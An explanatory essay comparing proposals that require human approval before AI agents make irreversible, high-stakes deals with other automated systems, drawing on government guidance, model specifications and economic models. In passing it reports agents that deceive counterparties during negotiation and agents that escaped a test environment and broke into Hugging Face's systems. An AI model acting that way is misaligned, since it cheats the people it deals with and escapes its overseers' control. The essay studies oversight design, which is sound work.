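# Should AI agents need human approval before irreversible dealings with other AI agents?

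## What would the rule forbid?

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal by planning and taking actions itself, such as sending messages, buying things or changing files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a system that "uses a large language model to plan and execute self-directed actions" towards goals that people have specified. A large language model is the kind of AI that also powers chatbots. The Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* contrasts agents with chatbots, which answer and then wait. An agent acts, checks the results and changes course when things go wrong.

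*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the study that the Australian department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, defines an agent's principal as the person or organisation on whose authority it acts and to whom others ultimately attribute its actions. If a company's agent orders forty servers, the supplier will assume that the company has ordered them. The supplier is the counterparty, the other side of the dealing. How freely the agent may act depends largely on how it is configured. The software around the model can include checkpoints where the agent waits for approval, so the same model can run with a pause before every step or with no pauses.

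Agents already work across organisational boundaries. In purchasing, Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within limits Walmart has set, although Reid and colleagues note that the supplier's side is still human. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, July 2026) reported that agents were negotiating terms and closing deals while companies were still working out how much authority to give them. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. It lets holders of certain bank cards authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made it. *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed in November with a wallet that lets its "dots", personal assistants inside ChatGPT, complete purchases, at first for a limited number of US subscribers.

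Customer service is also moving toward agents dealing with other agents. Businesses run agents that handle refunds and account changes, and Reid and colleagues observe that a growing share of the requests reaching them come from other agents. In one of OpenAI's examples, from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

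The rule would forbid an AI agent from starting a high-stakes, irreversible dealing with another automated system until a human has approved that specific act. The dealing might be a contract, a legal dispute or a response to a cyber attack. "Automated system" means any software that acts without a person reviewing each act, including AI agents and older rule-based programs such as trading algorithms. Most official proposals for human approval are less strict.

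Sign-off means approval of one specific act before it takes effect. A manager who says "Find me some servers" has not signed off on anything, but could sign off on "Buy forty of this model from this seller, at this price, for delivery on the 12th." In *When Agents Meet*, a piece from the software company Salesforce, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine an assistant that talks to the sales agents of three car dealerships, returns with a recommendation and asks whether to put down the deposit. Under the rule, the assistant could talk to the sales agents without approval, but it would have to ask before paying the deposit if the deposit met the rule's conditions.

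The rule requires human approval only when an act meets all four of its conditions, so the wording of each condition matters a good deal.

### Irreversibility

An act is irreversible here if the agent's own side cannot undo it without unacceptable losses once the counterparty has received it or relied on it. Handing over confidential data is a clear case. A company whose agent has sent a customer list to a supplier's agent can ask the supplier to delete it, but cannot control what the supplier's agent does with it in the meantime.

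A card payment is harder to classify. The buyer can ask the bank to reverse it through a chargeback, a procedure for disputed transactions, and may well get the money back. But the bank applies the card network's grounds and deadlines, the grounds may not include regret over an agent's choice, and the merchant can contest the claim. A payment for a pair of shoes is reversible enough, but it would be rash to count on a chargeback to recover a deposit on a machine that the seller has started to build.

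Both cases are awkward because part of the answer depends on somebody else. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. Once an action commits one organisation to another, or data passes between them, the organisation that started it cannot reverse it alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the law, all of which work at human or legal speed.

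Irreversibility comes in degrees, and the degree changes with time. A minute after an agent places an order, the seller may have done nothing and will cancel for free. By evening, it may have set stock aside and turned another buyer away. Once it has shipped the goods or booked subcontractors to install them, cancelling costs somebody money. The same order becomes harder to reverse as the seller relies on it, and the buyer usually cannot see how far the seller has done so. Automation can remove the chance to cancel for free, because a seller's agent may book the haulier two seconds after the order arrives. A contract can protect that chance by giving the buyer a cancellation window, a fixed period in which to withdraw.

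So a list of irreversible acts would not be enough. A workable rule would probably also need a cut-off, such as requiring approval for any commitment that would cost more than a tenth of its value to cancel an hour later. The agent, or whoever configures it, would often have to estimate that cost.

### Stakes

Some dealings are high-stakes for any company. In an interview that 鲍 summarises in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the procurement start-up Lio, describes supply contracts worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars, for which his company always keeps a human engineer involved. Whether a smaller deal is high-stakes depends on the buyer. Keil says that before agents, large companies did not negotiate purchases under $50,000 because they lacked the staff. A mistake of that size could bankrupt a small firm. A single threshold would therefore either send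 large companies too many approval requests or leave small ones exposed.

A threshold that applies only to single purchases can miss large totals. If the threshold is $10,000, an agent that makes 200 purchases of $900 each spends $180,000 without needing approval. It may simply be restocking a warehouse, with no intent to evade the rule. The obvious fix is to count the running total as well as each purchase. Reid and colleagues include hard limits on an agent's cumulative consumption and rate of action among their controls, though they concede that the thresholds are difficult to set. The total also has to include every copy of the agent, because a company can start many instances from one specification, and twenty of them spending $9,000 each would also spend $180,000.

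Money is an incomplete measure of what an agent gives up. Venkit and colleagues ran simulations in which buyer and seller agents bargained over ten features of a car sale, including price, warranty, trade-in and delivery date. Even when the agents knew the other side's priorities, they traded concessions badly. Sellers gave away preferred models, colours and interiors while the final price moved by less than $1,000. This is one vendor's simulation, and the sums are small. Still, a threshold based only on price would have missed almost everything the sellers gave up, and it would never apply when an agent hands over data for free.

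### The other side

On an advertising exchange, software acting for advertisers bids against other software, and the exchange settles each auction in milliseconds. The case for singling out dealings between automated systems is that a human counterparty may notice a strange order before acting on it. Reid and colleagues warn that when both sides are automated, the chance to intervene may pass before a principal can use it, unless someone has built in a point for review.

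But software does not always identify itself, as a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there at the user's direction. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example through a user-agent string, a short line of text that a program sends to a website to identify itself. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon alleged that it could not distinguish the assistant's activity from a human customer's.

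Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, vacated it on 4 August, as Cooley reported in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court thought Amazon unlikely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The ruling does not settle whether agents should have to identify themselves. But if, as alleged, one of the world's largest retailers cannot tell who is shopping in its own store, a mid-sized firm's purchasing agent is unlikely to do better with a seller it has never met.

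A drafter could treat a counterparty as human unless it declares otherwise, or as automated unless there is good evidence of a person. The first option rewards silence, because a seller whose agent doesn't disclose that it is automated gets faster deals. The second removes that advantage, but it also brings so many dealings with humans under the rule that limiting it to AI counterparties hardly narrows it. The second still seems the better default, since a mistake leads only to an unnecessary request for approval.

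### The first move

Here, an agent initiates a dealing if it makes the first binding or hostile move, rather than answering one. Enquiries do not count. *OpenAI nutzt vier deutsche Digitalplattformen für KI-Helfer dots* (iBusiness, 2026) reports that in Germany OpenAI's AI helper, dots, can research offers and fill shopping baskets, and that the comparison site Check24 is among the launch partners. Filling a basket does not count as initiating, because it binds nobody. An agent that goes on to place the order, when the seller has not addressed an offer to it, has clearly made the first move.

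Suppose a supplier's agent offers ten servers at a stated price, and the buyer's agent replies with an order for forty and a three-year maintenance contract. Most of that order is new, even though it is a reply. If every reply were exempt, an agent could escape the rule by waiting for a message and then answering with whatever it liked. The sensible reading is that a reply counts as a first move to the extent that it goes further than the message it answers. The same reading would cover an agent that answers a complaint with a lawsuit, or a probe of its network with an attack.

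A plain acceptance is a harder case. If the supplier's agent makes a firm offer and the buyer's agent accepts it unchanged, the buyer has only responded but now owes the money. Taken literally, the rule would let an agent accept an offer of any size without asking anyone. A drafter could prevent this by counting each side's first binding act as a separate initiation, so that the rule covers acceptances too. But "initiating" would then mean little more than "committing", and the rule would cover far more acts.

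### The server purchase

Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an example. A company sends a procurement agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace, where each supplier has an agent that can negotiate and close deals. The company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems with the servers that run the negotiation stretch the talks over several days. Partway through, the person responsible at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access-management system, the software that records who may do what.

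The buyer's agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it misses the correction and keeps bargaining with a limit of $20,000. The two agents agree on quantity, price and delivery, and the buyer's agent closes the deal at more than $10,000. Its own records show that it stayed within its authority. The company is now committed to a purchase it did not mean to authorise, and it cannot simply delete the order because the seller is a separate organisation. Its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

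With sign-off, the agent would have settled the terms, then shown a person the number of servers, the seller and the price before committing. Whoever had just cut the limit to $10,000 would have seen that the price was higher and either refused or sent the agent back to ask for fewer servers. The seller would not have shipped anything yet, so refusing would have lost only a little goodwill. The negotiation had already taken days, so the wait would not have mattered much.

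Whether a request for approval would have stopped the purchase depends on who received it, though, since a colleague who remembered only the original $20,000 limit might have approved it. The agent could also have caught this error with a simpler check that needs no human, by looking up its limit again immediately before closing. But if nobody had noticed that $20,000 was wrong, the agent would have found the same wrong limit, whereas a request to approve a purchase at, say, $17,000 would have given someone another chance to notice the mistake.

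The rule might not have required sign-off here, although the example suggests it would. The counterparty was plainly an agent, but a company with a $25,000 threshold would have let the deal through. And if the seller's last message was a firm offer, the buyer's agent arguably only answered it.

### Stricter and looser versions

The $20,000 limit was itself a form of human approval. It was a standing mandate, which is authority given in advance for a class of acts within stated limits, so that each act doesn't need a separate decision. The mandate that failed had gone out of date. Sign-off and standing mandates both fall between outright prohibition and free action.

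At the strict end, eBay's user agreement bars buy-for-me agents and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review" unless eBay has given permission. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI 'Buy-For-Me' Agents* reported that these terms would take effect on 20 February 2026. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents* compares the old and new wording. The earlier version already barred robots and other automated means without permission, so the change mainly made the ban explicit. Because the new terms list buy-for-me agents separately from flows without human review, a shopper who uses such an agent may be in breach even if they approve every purchase.

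Sign-off is the next step down. OpenAI's refund example belongs at this level, although a $300 request that the user can withdraw would fall well outside the strict rule. Pactum's negotiations for Walmart run on a standing mandate with preset limits. At the loosest level, the agent acts freely and people review the results afterwards. Automated pricing is close to this, because large retailers' systems change prices in response to competitors' live prices many times a day, too often for a manager to approve each change.

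A company can move along the range over time. Keil says Lio's customers start by signing off on every round of a negotiation, on purchases of $10,000 or $20,000, with the agent proposing and a person confirming. As trust grows, they let the agent negotiate alone, first over a few thousand dollars and later over tens or even hundreds of thousands. Keil sells the product, so his claim that trust grows steadily deserves some caution, but he describes a way a company could relax approval by amount. Under the strict rule, the company would have to stop relaxing it at the high-stakes threshold.

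## Who has proposed human sign-off, and what do they ask for?

No government or AI company seems to have proposed requiring human approval before any irreversible dealing between AI agents. Several have asked for human approval before an agent does something irreversible, expensive or otherwise serious, usually whether or not the other party is an AI agent. The most detailed proposals come from Australia, Singapore and a group of national cyber security agencies, and all are advisory. The European Union has a law on human oversight of certain AI systems, and a bill in the US Senate would regulate agents that act for consumers online. OpenAI and Anthropic instruct their models on when to stop and ask.

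### What would need approval

Reid and colleagues come closest to the wording of the strict rule. They suggest that a company require its explicit approval before its agent commits to "irreversible or high-value transactions". They offer this as a remedy for deceptive bargaining, in which an agent negotiates with tactics that its principal might consider unfair. The agent may claim to have finished a job when it hasn't, or deal honestly for months and then cheat when the stakes are highest. A person who sees the final terms could catch a bad price, but probably not a lie that one agent told the other during the negotiation.

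They recommend the same control for unauthorised purchases, advising companies to define which actions are highly consequential, such as a purchase or a bid above a certain value, and to make the agent stop for a person's approval before taking them. They acknowledge that this is slower and makes the system harder to scale. In both places they list approval among the things a company can do by itself, whereas a cancellation window, for example, needs the other participants' agreement.

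Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) casts a wider net. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reached version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it in June. It gives four kinds of checkpoint at which an organisation could require approval:

- High-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create legal liability.
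- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a chosen amount.

Read literally, the second item would require approval for every email. IMDA is very unlikely to intend that, since it calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale and says only that checkpoints "can include" the items on the list. The third item is useful because it could catch a sudden run of small purchases that each stay under a price threshold.

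The most cautious advice comes from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced on 1 May. They advise organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions "without prior human approval". Their examples are mostly technical, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the organisation's network and deleting critical records. They also say an agent's request to delete logs should be quarantined until a person has reviewed it.

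In one of their scenarios, which is closer to commerce, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Requiring a person to approve each large payment would give the company a chance to notice, as long as the request reached that person by a route the attacker did not control.

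The agencies go further than the strict rule in one respect, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to stop them from moving into riskier work by themselves. A company that followed this advice would not give an agent a high-stakes contract to negotiate, so approval would mainly guard against an agent straying beyond its job.

Meeting any one of the main conditions in each of the three proposals can be enough to call for approval, while the strict rule applies only when all four of its conditions are met. For example, any of the three proposals could call for approval before an agent pays a carpenter $50,000, because the payment is high-value and IMDA would also class it as irreversible. The strict rule would not apply if the carpenter reads and answers messages personally, because there is no automated counterparty. It would also not apply to a $30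 part that the buyer cannot return, although that purchase is irreversible.

### Who decides, and what happens if nobody answers

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They recommend sorting actions in advance by likely impact, probability and reversibility. This is sensible, but the agent can still influence which actions get reviewed. If the rule depends on how much a purchase would cost to cancel, and the agent supplies the estimate, an estimate that is too low can let the purchase go through without approval.

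Reid and colleagues assign approval to the principal, which in a large company could mean anyone authorised to spend the money. IMDA adds that reviewers need enough expertise to judge the action. It recommends short requests that state the risk instead of long logs, and suggests letting people edit a complex plan, not just accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, organisations could require the reviewer to give written reasons. A good request to buy forty servers would therefore fit on a phone screen and show the price, the seller and the deadline for cancelling free of charge.

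IMDA says to deny an action by default if the reviewer is unavailable, or if it is a new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval policy. This is usually tolerable for purchases, where the buyer misses an offer and pays a little more the next week. The same default could do much more harm in cyber defence, because an intruder can continue an attack while the agent waits for approval. The strict rule also contains this default, even if its drafter never mentions it, because the agent may not act without a sign-off.

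The proposals differ more on how long an approval lasts. IMDA includes a case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files without asking, but it needs the user's approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for the session. Approval to run a command can last permanently for a given project or command. Tencent also lets users relax the defaults on low-risk projects so that constant requests don't wear them out.

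Permanent approval can let through later commands that resemble the approved one but do more, and Tencent has tried to address this in CodeBuddy. If a developer has permanently approved a command that fetches documentation from a website, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again when a similar command also writes an unexpected file. This is a practical compromise, but the original approval still covers later commands unless CodeBuddy flags them. The strict rule would require separate approval for each high-stakes act, even if a person had already approved many of the same kind.

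The Five Eyes agencies also suggest that several agents, rather than a person, approve actions of moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they suggest requiring both agreement among agents and approval by a human. This is more than the strict rule requires, since a human's approval alone would not be enough.

### What the law requires

None of this advice creates a legal duty. Reid and colleagues wrote for a government department, but they say they make no policy recommendations, and their report does not commit the Australian government to anything. IMDA's framework is a voluntary set of good practices. The Five Eyes agencies say their guidance is general and is not legal advice.

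Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is binding law. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not generally require those people to approve each action. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust automated output too much), override the output and stop the system.

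The EU AI Act makes one exception, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. So EU lawmakers have been willing to require sign-off on a specific decision where they thought an error would be serious enough.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it was not written for commerce between agents. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and an agent that buys servers would not normally count. The Act's preamble also excludes components used solely for cyber security from the high-risk category for safety components of critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August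 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Even after the rules take effect, Article 14 will rarely apply to irreversible dealings between AI agents.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a law mainly intended to give AI agents access to large online platforms. His office's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would give users of platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month the right to appoint an agent to act for them. These platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms, so they would find it hard to keep a blanket ban on agents that make purchases, such as the one in eBay's user agreement.

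The draft AI AGENT Act requires the agent's authority to be "scope-limited, and revocable", which describes ongoing authorization. The agent must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records. Users cannot waive these duties. Neither the draft's list of duties nor the summary in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* includes a duty to get approval for a particular act.

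A duty of care might sometimes require an agent to check with its user before acting. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. A prudent human assistant would probably have checked first, and a regulator might expect the same of an agent. The draft also lets the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, set special terms for agents in particular commercial settings, including the scope of their access. The commission could conceivably use that power to require approval for large payments, though the draft does not require it to do so.

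Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when a properly identified agent acts without authority. Sign-off would make both questions easier to answer, because it would create a record of the user agreeing to the deal.

Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. It was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was still pending when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. The same day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Warner cited the incident in support of his proposals. An approval rule would have done little to stop it, since agents that have escaped their controls are unlikely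 to wait for human approval.

### What AI companies tell their models

AI companies can also build caution into the model itself. An early version of the idea appears in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal, Miles Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI. The paper argues that users should have to authorise decisions that are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. Its example is an agent that starts a large, irreversible financial transaction on its own.

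OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has since taken a more flexible approach. Its 2025 versions describe an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the goals the model may pursue and the side effects it may cause, such as spending money or giving data to third parties. Within that scope, the model can work without constantly checking in, but it should be alert to high-stakes decisions where it makes sense to pause and ask. OpenAI also tells its models that text arriving through tools has no authority by default, so a buyer's agent should not follow orders merely because a supplier's agent includes them in a message.

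In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when a model is working autonomously. It says a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. Because waiting can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic also encourages Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that people can easily reverse.

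Anthropic also instructs Claude to treat an approval relayed by an agent that lacks the authority to give it as a report that somebody approved. Claude should check such reports against other information when the consequences are serious, especially if the act is harmful or irrevocable. For example, if Claude is acting for a buyer and the supplier's agent writes that the buyer's manager has already agreed to forty servers, Claude should not take that as the manager's sign-off. Any approval rule would need a provision like this, or agents could satisfy the rule with hearsay.

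These instructions reach every customer who uses the models, including small firms that would never write an approval policy. But they only shape how a model tends to behave, and a model can misjudge a situation or fail to follow an instruction. For higher-risk actions, IMDA recommends considering fixed controls in the surrounding software over prompt instructions. A payment tool that cannot run without a person's approval is more dependable than a model trained to ask for it.

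### The other side and the first move

In almost all of these texts, whether an agent needs approval depends on how serious the act is. A rule about counterparties might build on the few partial exceptions.

Reid and colleagues write almost entirely about agents dealing with other agents, but the approval they recommend depends on irreversibility or value, not on whether the counterparty is automated. Their closest equivalent to a rule on opening dealings is a separate control for agents that meet strangers on the open internet. They advise a company to decide in advance which outside counterparties its agents may deal with, at what stakes, after how much verification, and when to withdraw. That policy would apply equally if the stranger made contact first, and it does not require approval of each deal.

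When a user connects CodeBuddy to a new MCP server, a service that gives an agent access to outside tools or data, it asks the user to confirm that they trust the server. This check depends on the server being new, which software can easily detect. But connecting commits the user to very little, and once the user has trusted the server, later and more important actions may go through under the ordinary rules.

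The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list data leaving the network as one of the points where a person might have to approve an agent's action. On a broad reading, this would cover every message an agent sends to an outside system or person, even a harmless enquiry about prices.

Warner's draft does single out other AI systems, though for another reason. It bars an agent from passing the user's authority to another company's agent without the user's express and specific authorisation. An AI travel agent would need permission to hand a hotel booking to a specialist's agent. It could negotiate with the hotel's own agent without permission, because that agent is a counterparty and does not receive the user's authority.

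Of these texts, only OpenAI's 2023 paper uses the word "initiating" in an example that resembles the strict rule. Even there, the word seems to mean that the agent starts a payment by itself. A payment in reply to a seller's invoice would be just as large and irreversible, and nothing in the paper's argument suggests exempting it from approval.

| Text | What triggers approval | Does it matter if the counterparty is an agent? | Is a first move treated differently from a reply? | Who approves | Does it bind? |
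|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Irreversible or high-value transactions | It is the setting of the study, but not a condition | No | The principal | No |
| IMDA | High stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour or a user's own limit | No | No | A human with relevant expertise | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | High-impact actions and those where errors are costly | No | No | A human, plus agreement among agents for high stakes | No |
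| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Remote biometric identification; otherwise general oversight | No | No | Two people for a biometric match | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI AGENT Act draft, Office of Senator Mark Warner | Passing the user's authority to another company or agent | Only if it takes over the user's authority | No | The user | Not unless enacted |
| OpenAI's 2023 paper | Decisions too important to risk an error | No | The example mentions initiating a payment | The user | No |
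| OpenAI's Model Spec | High-stakes decisions, or acts outside the agreed scope | No, though messages from tools carry no authority | No | The user or the business deploying the model | Guides OpenAI's models; no legal force |
| Anthropic's constitution | Potentially destructive actions | Claude should check approvals that agents relay | No | A human with the authority to approve | Guides Claude; no legal force |
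| The strict rule | A high-stakes, irreversible first move towards an automated system | Yes | Yes | A human, for each act | Yes, if adopted |

### How far the strict rule goes beyond them

The strict rule would turn advice into a prohibition. Under the current guidance, a company can decide that a $50,000 purchase is routine, let its agent proceed and answer only to its shareholders. The strict rule would forbid this if the purchase met the four conditions, even if the deal turned out well.

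It would also forbid the compromise that most of these drafters accept, where a person approves a type of act once and the agent can then repeat it without asking. Tencent's permanent approvals, OpenAI's agreed scope and Warner's revocable authority all depend on that compromise. The change would most affect businesses that make thousands of similar purchases. It would hardly affect a firm that buys one building a year, because a person would sign for that anyway.

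But the rule would cover fewer acts than the guidance does. Read literally, it exempts plain acceptances of any size and would let an agent wire $5 million to a human seller without human approval. Reid and colleagues, IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies probably wouldn't be comfortable with either.

The strict rule is tougher than the existing proposals on the acts it covers, but it omits others that look just as dangerous. A drafter who wanted to stay close to those proposals would require approval for high-stakes, irreversible acts and drop the other two conditions, which concern automated counterparties and who moves first. Keeping those conditions requires a separate argument. Reid and colleagues' warning about the speed of deals with automated counterparties gives some support for the first, but none of the drafters offers a comparable reason for treating the first move differently from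 the reply.

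## Why might binding moves between agents need special care?

A company that waits to sign a contract can still sign it tomorrow, but once it signs, it may be unable to back out. Being able to decide later therefore has value in itself. Economists have calculated this value, first for wild land and later for factories, and their reasoning also applies to a contract that an agent is about to close.

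*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At a discount rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386 in today's money, because the firm never ends up with a factory making $50 widgets. The freedom to wait is therefore worth $86.

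Waiting is not always right. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because it would lose more from a year without sales than it would gain from the chance to avoid a mistake. Pindyck adds that a firm sometimes has to invest quickly to get in before a competitor.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had made a similar argument in 1974 about whether to develop a piece of land. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) proves that their result has the same mathematical form as the later theory of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. In both, the value of waiting is the average payoff from choosing after learning the facts, minus the payoff from choosing now on the basis of averages. This value can never be negative if waiting is free, but Fisher stresses that it exists only because the decision maker learns something in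 the meantime. If Pindyck's firm waited a year and then built without looking at the price, its plan would be worth about $273, $27 less than building at once.

A pause for human approval can fail in the same way. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. An order for servers usually gets no better by sitting in a manager's inbox for an hour. The new information has to come from the manager, who may know, for example, that the company is about to close the office the servers are for.

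### When sign-off pays

Suppose an agent proposes deals that turn out well with probability p. A good deal gains the company G and a bad one loses it L. If nobody reviews the deals, the company earns an average of pG − (1 − p)L per deal.

Now add a reviewer who stops a share d of the bad deals and wrongly refuses a share f of the good ones. Each review costs c, which covers the reviewer's time and the cost of delay. The company now earns p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c. Subtracting the first amount from the second shows that sign-off pays when

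(1 − p)dL > pfG + c

The left side is the losses that the reviewer prevents. The right side is the good deals that the reviewer turns away, plus the cost of the review. In these examples a good deal gains 100 and the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good deals:

| Case | p | L | d | c | Losses prevented | Good deals refused | Net gain from sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 0.6 | 120 | 0.5 | 5 | 24 | 3 | 16 |
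| Slow reviewer who misses more | 0.6 | 120 | 0.2 | 10 | 9.6 | 3 | −3.4 |
| Careful reviewer, deal is cheap to cancel | 0.6 | 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | −4 |
| Careful reviewer, reliable agent | 0.98 | 120 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.2 | 4.9 | −8.7 |
| Careful reviewer, reliable agent, very large loss | 0.98 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 4.9 | 10.1 |

Without review, the company in the first case would earn 12 per deal. The careful reviewer raises that to 28, and the slow one lowers it to 8.6. A perfect reviewer who cost nothing would add 48, which is the value of waiting in Fisher's sense.

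The table supports two of the strict rule's conditions, irreversibility and high stakes, because both increase L. It also suggests that as agents improve, sign-off becomes wasteful for ordinary deals but stays worthwhile for the rare deal that could ruin the company. In the first case, the reviewer must catch one bad deal in six for sign-off to break even, and a company can find out whether its reviewers do that well only by measuring their performance.

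The formula includes only the company's own losses. A lawmaker would also include harm to other people in L, which could justify reviews that the company would not pay for. The formula also assumes that the same deals arrive on the same terms whether or not anyone reviews them. That is reasonable for a factory inspecting widgets, but a counterparty can respond to the review.

### When the other side is also an agent

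A human seller might query a strange order, which gives the buyer a free second check. If a seller's agent accepts the order at once, the buyer loses both that check and the time in which it could have withdrawn cheaply.

Speed therefore raises L, but it also raises c. A human seller would hardly notice an hour's delay, whereas an agent with many buyers might sell the stock to someone else within a minute. Automating both sides makes sign-off more valuable but also makes the delay more harmful, and which effect is larger depends on the market. For a custom machine with one likely buyer, for example, an hour's delay would do almost no harm.

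Two agents may also make the same mistake because they run on the same model. Reid and colleagues expect counterparties to use the same few commercial models, and a company generally can't see which one the other side uses. Suppose the buyer's agent misreads a price per unit as a price per box in one order out of ten, and the seller's agent would overlook such an error one time in ten. If the two err independently, one order in a hundred goes through with the mistake. That rises to one in ten if they are copies of one model and misread the same orders. Hundreds of other firms that use the model could sign the same bad terms before anyone complains.

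A human reviewer can help here without being cleverer than the model, because people tend to make different mistakes. On the other hand, two copies of one model seem less likely to attach different meanings to a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised", which Reid and colleagues warn can happen between agents from different organisations.

### The pull to commit first

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) asks how a buyer could get a house for $16,000 when it is worth $20,000 to him and the seller knows it. Saying "I won't pay more" achieves little, because the seller knows he would. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets that price because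 he has ensured that he would lose money by paying more.

The same logic drives the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In a commercial version, two companies' agents negotiate over a joint project that will make $6,000. Each can insist on $5,000 or give way. If both insist, the project fails and each company owes its own customers $10,000 in penalties. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with company A's first, are:

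| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A insists** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

If A's agent can prove that it can't give way, B's agent can either give way and gain 1 or refuse and lose 10, so it gives way. In the driving version, A throws the steering wheel out of the window where B can see it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses that image to argue that different companies' assistants could enter an arms race to make the most convincing commitments.

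The trouble starts when both agents commit before either knows the other has. Schelling imagines negotiators who bargain by post, with each letter binding as soon as its writer signs it. If the letters cross, both sides are bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale. In the table, both companies then lose $10,000. The risk may still seem worth taking. If A's agent thinks there is less than a 2 in 13 chance (about 15%) that B has already committed, and expects B to give way otherwise, insisting beats giving way on average, and B's agent can reason the same way.

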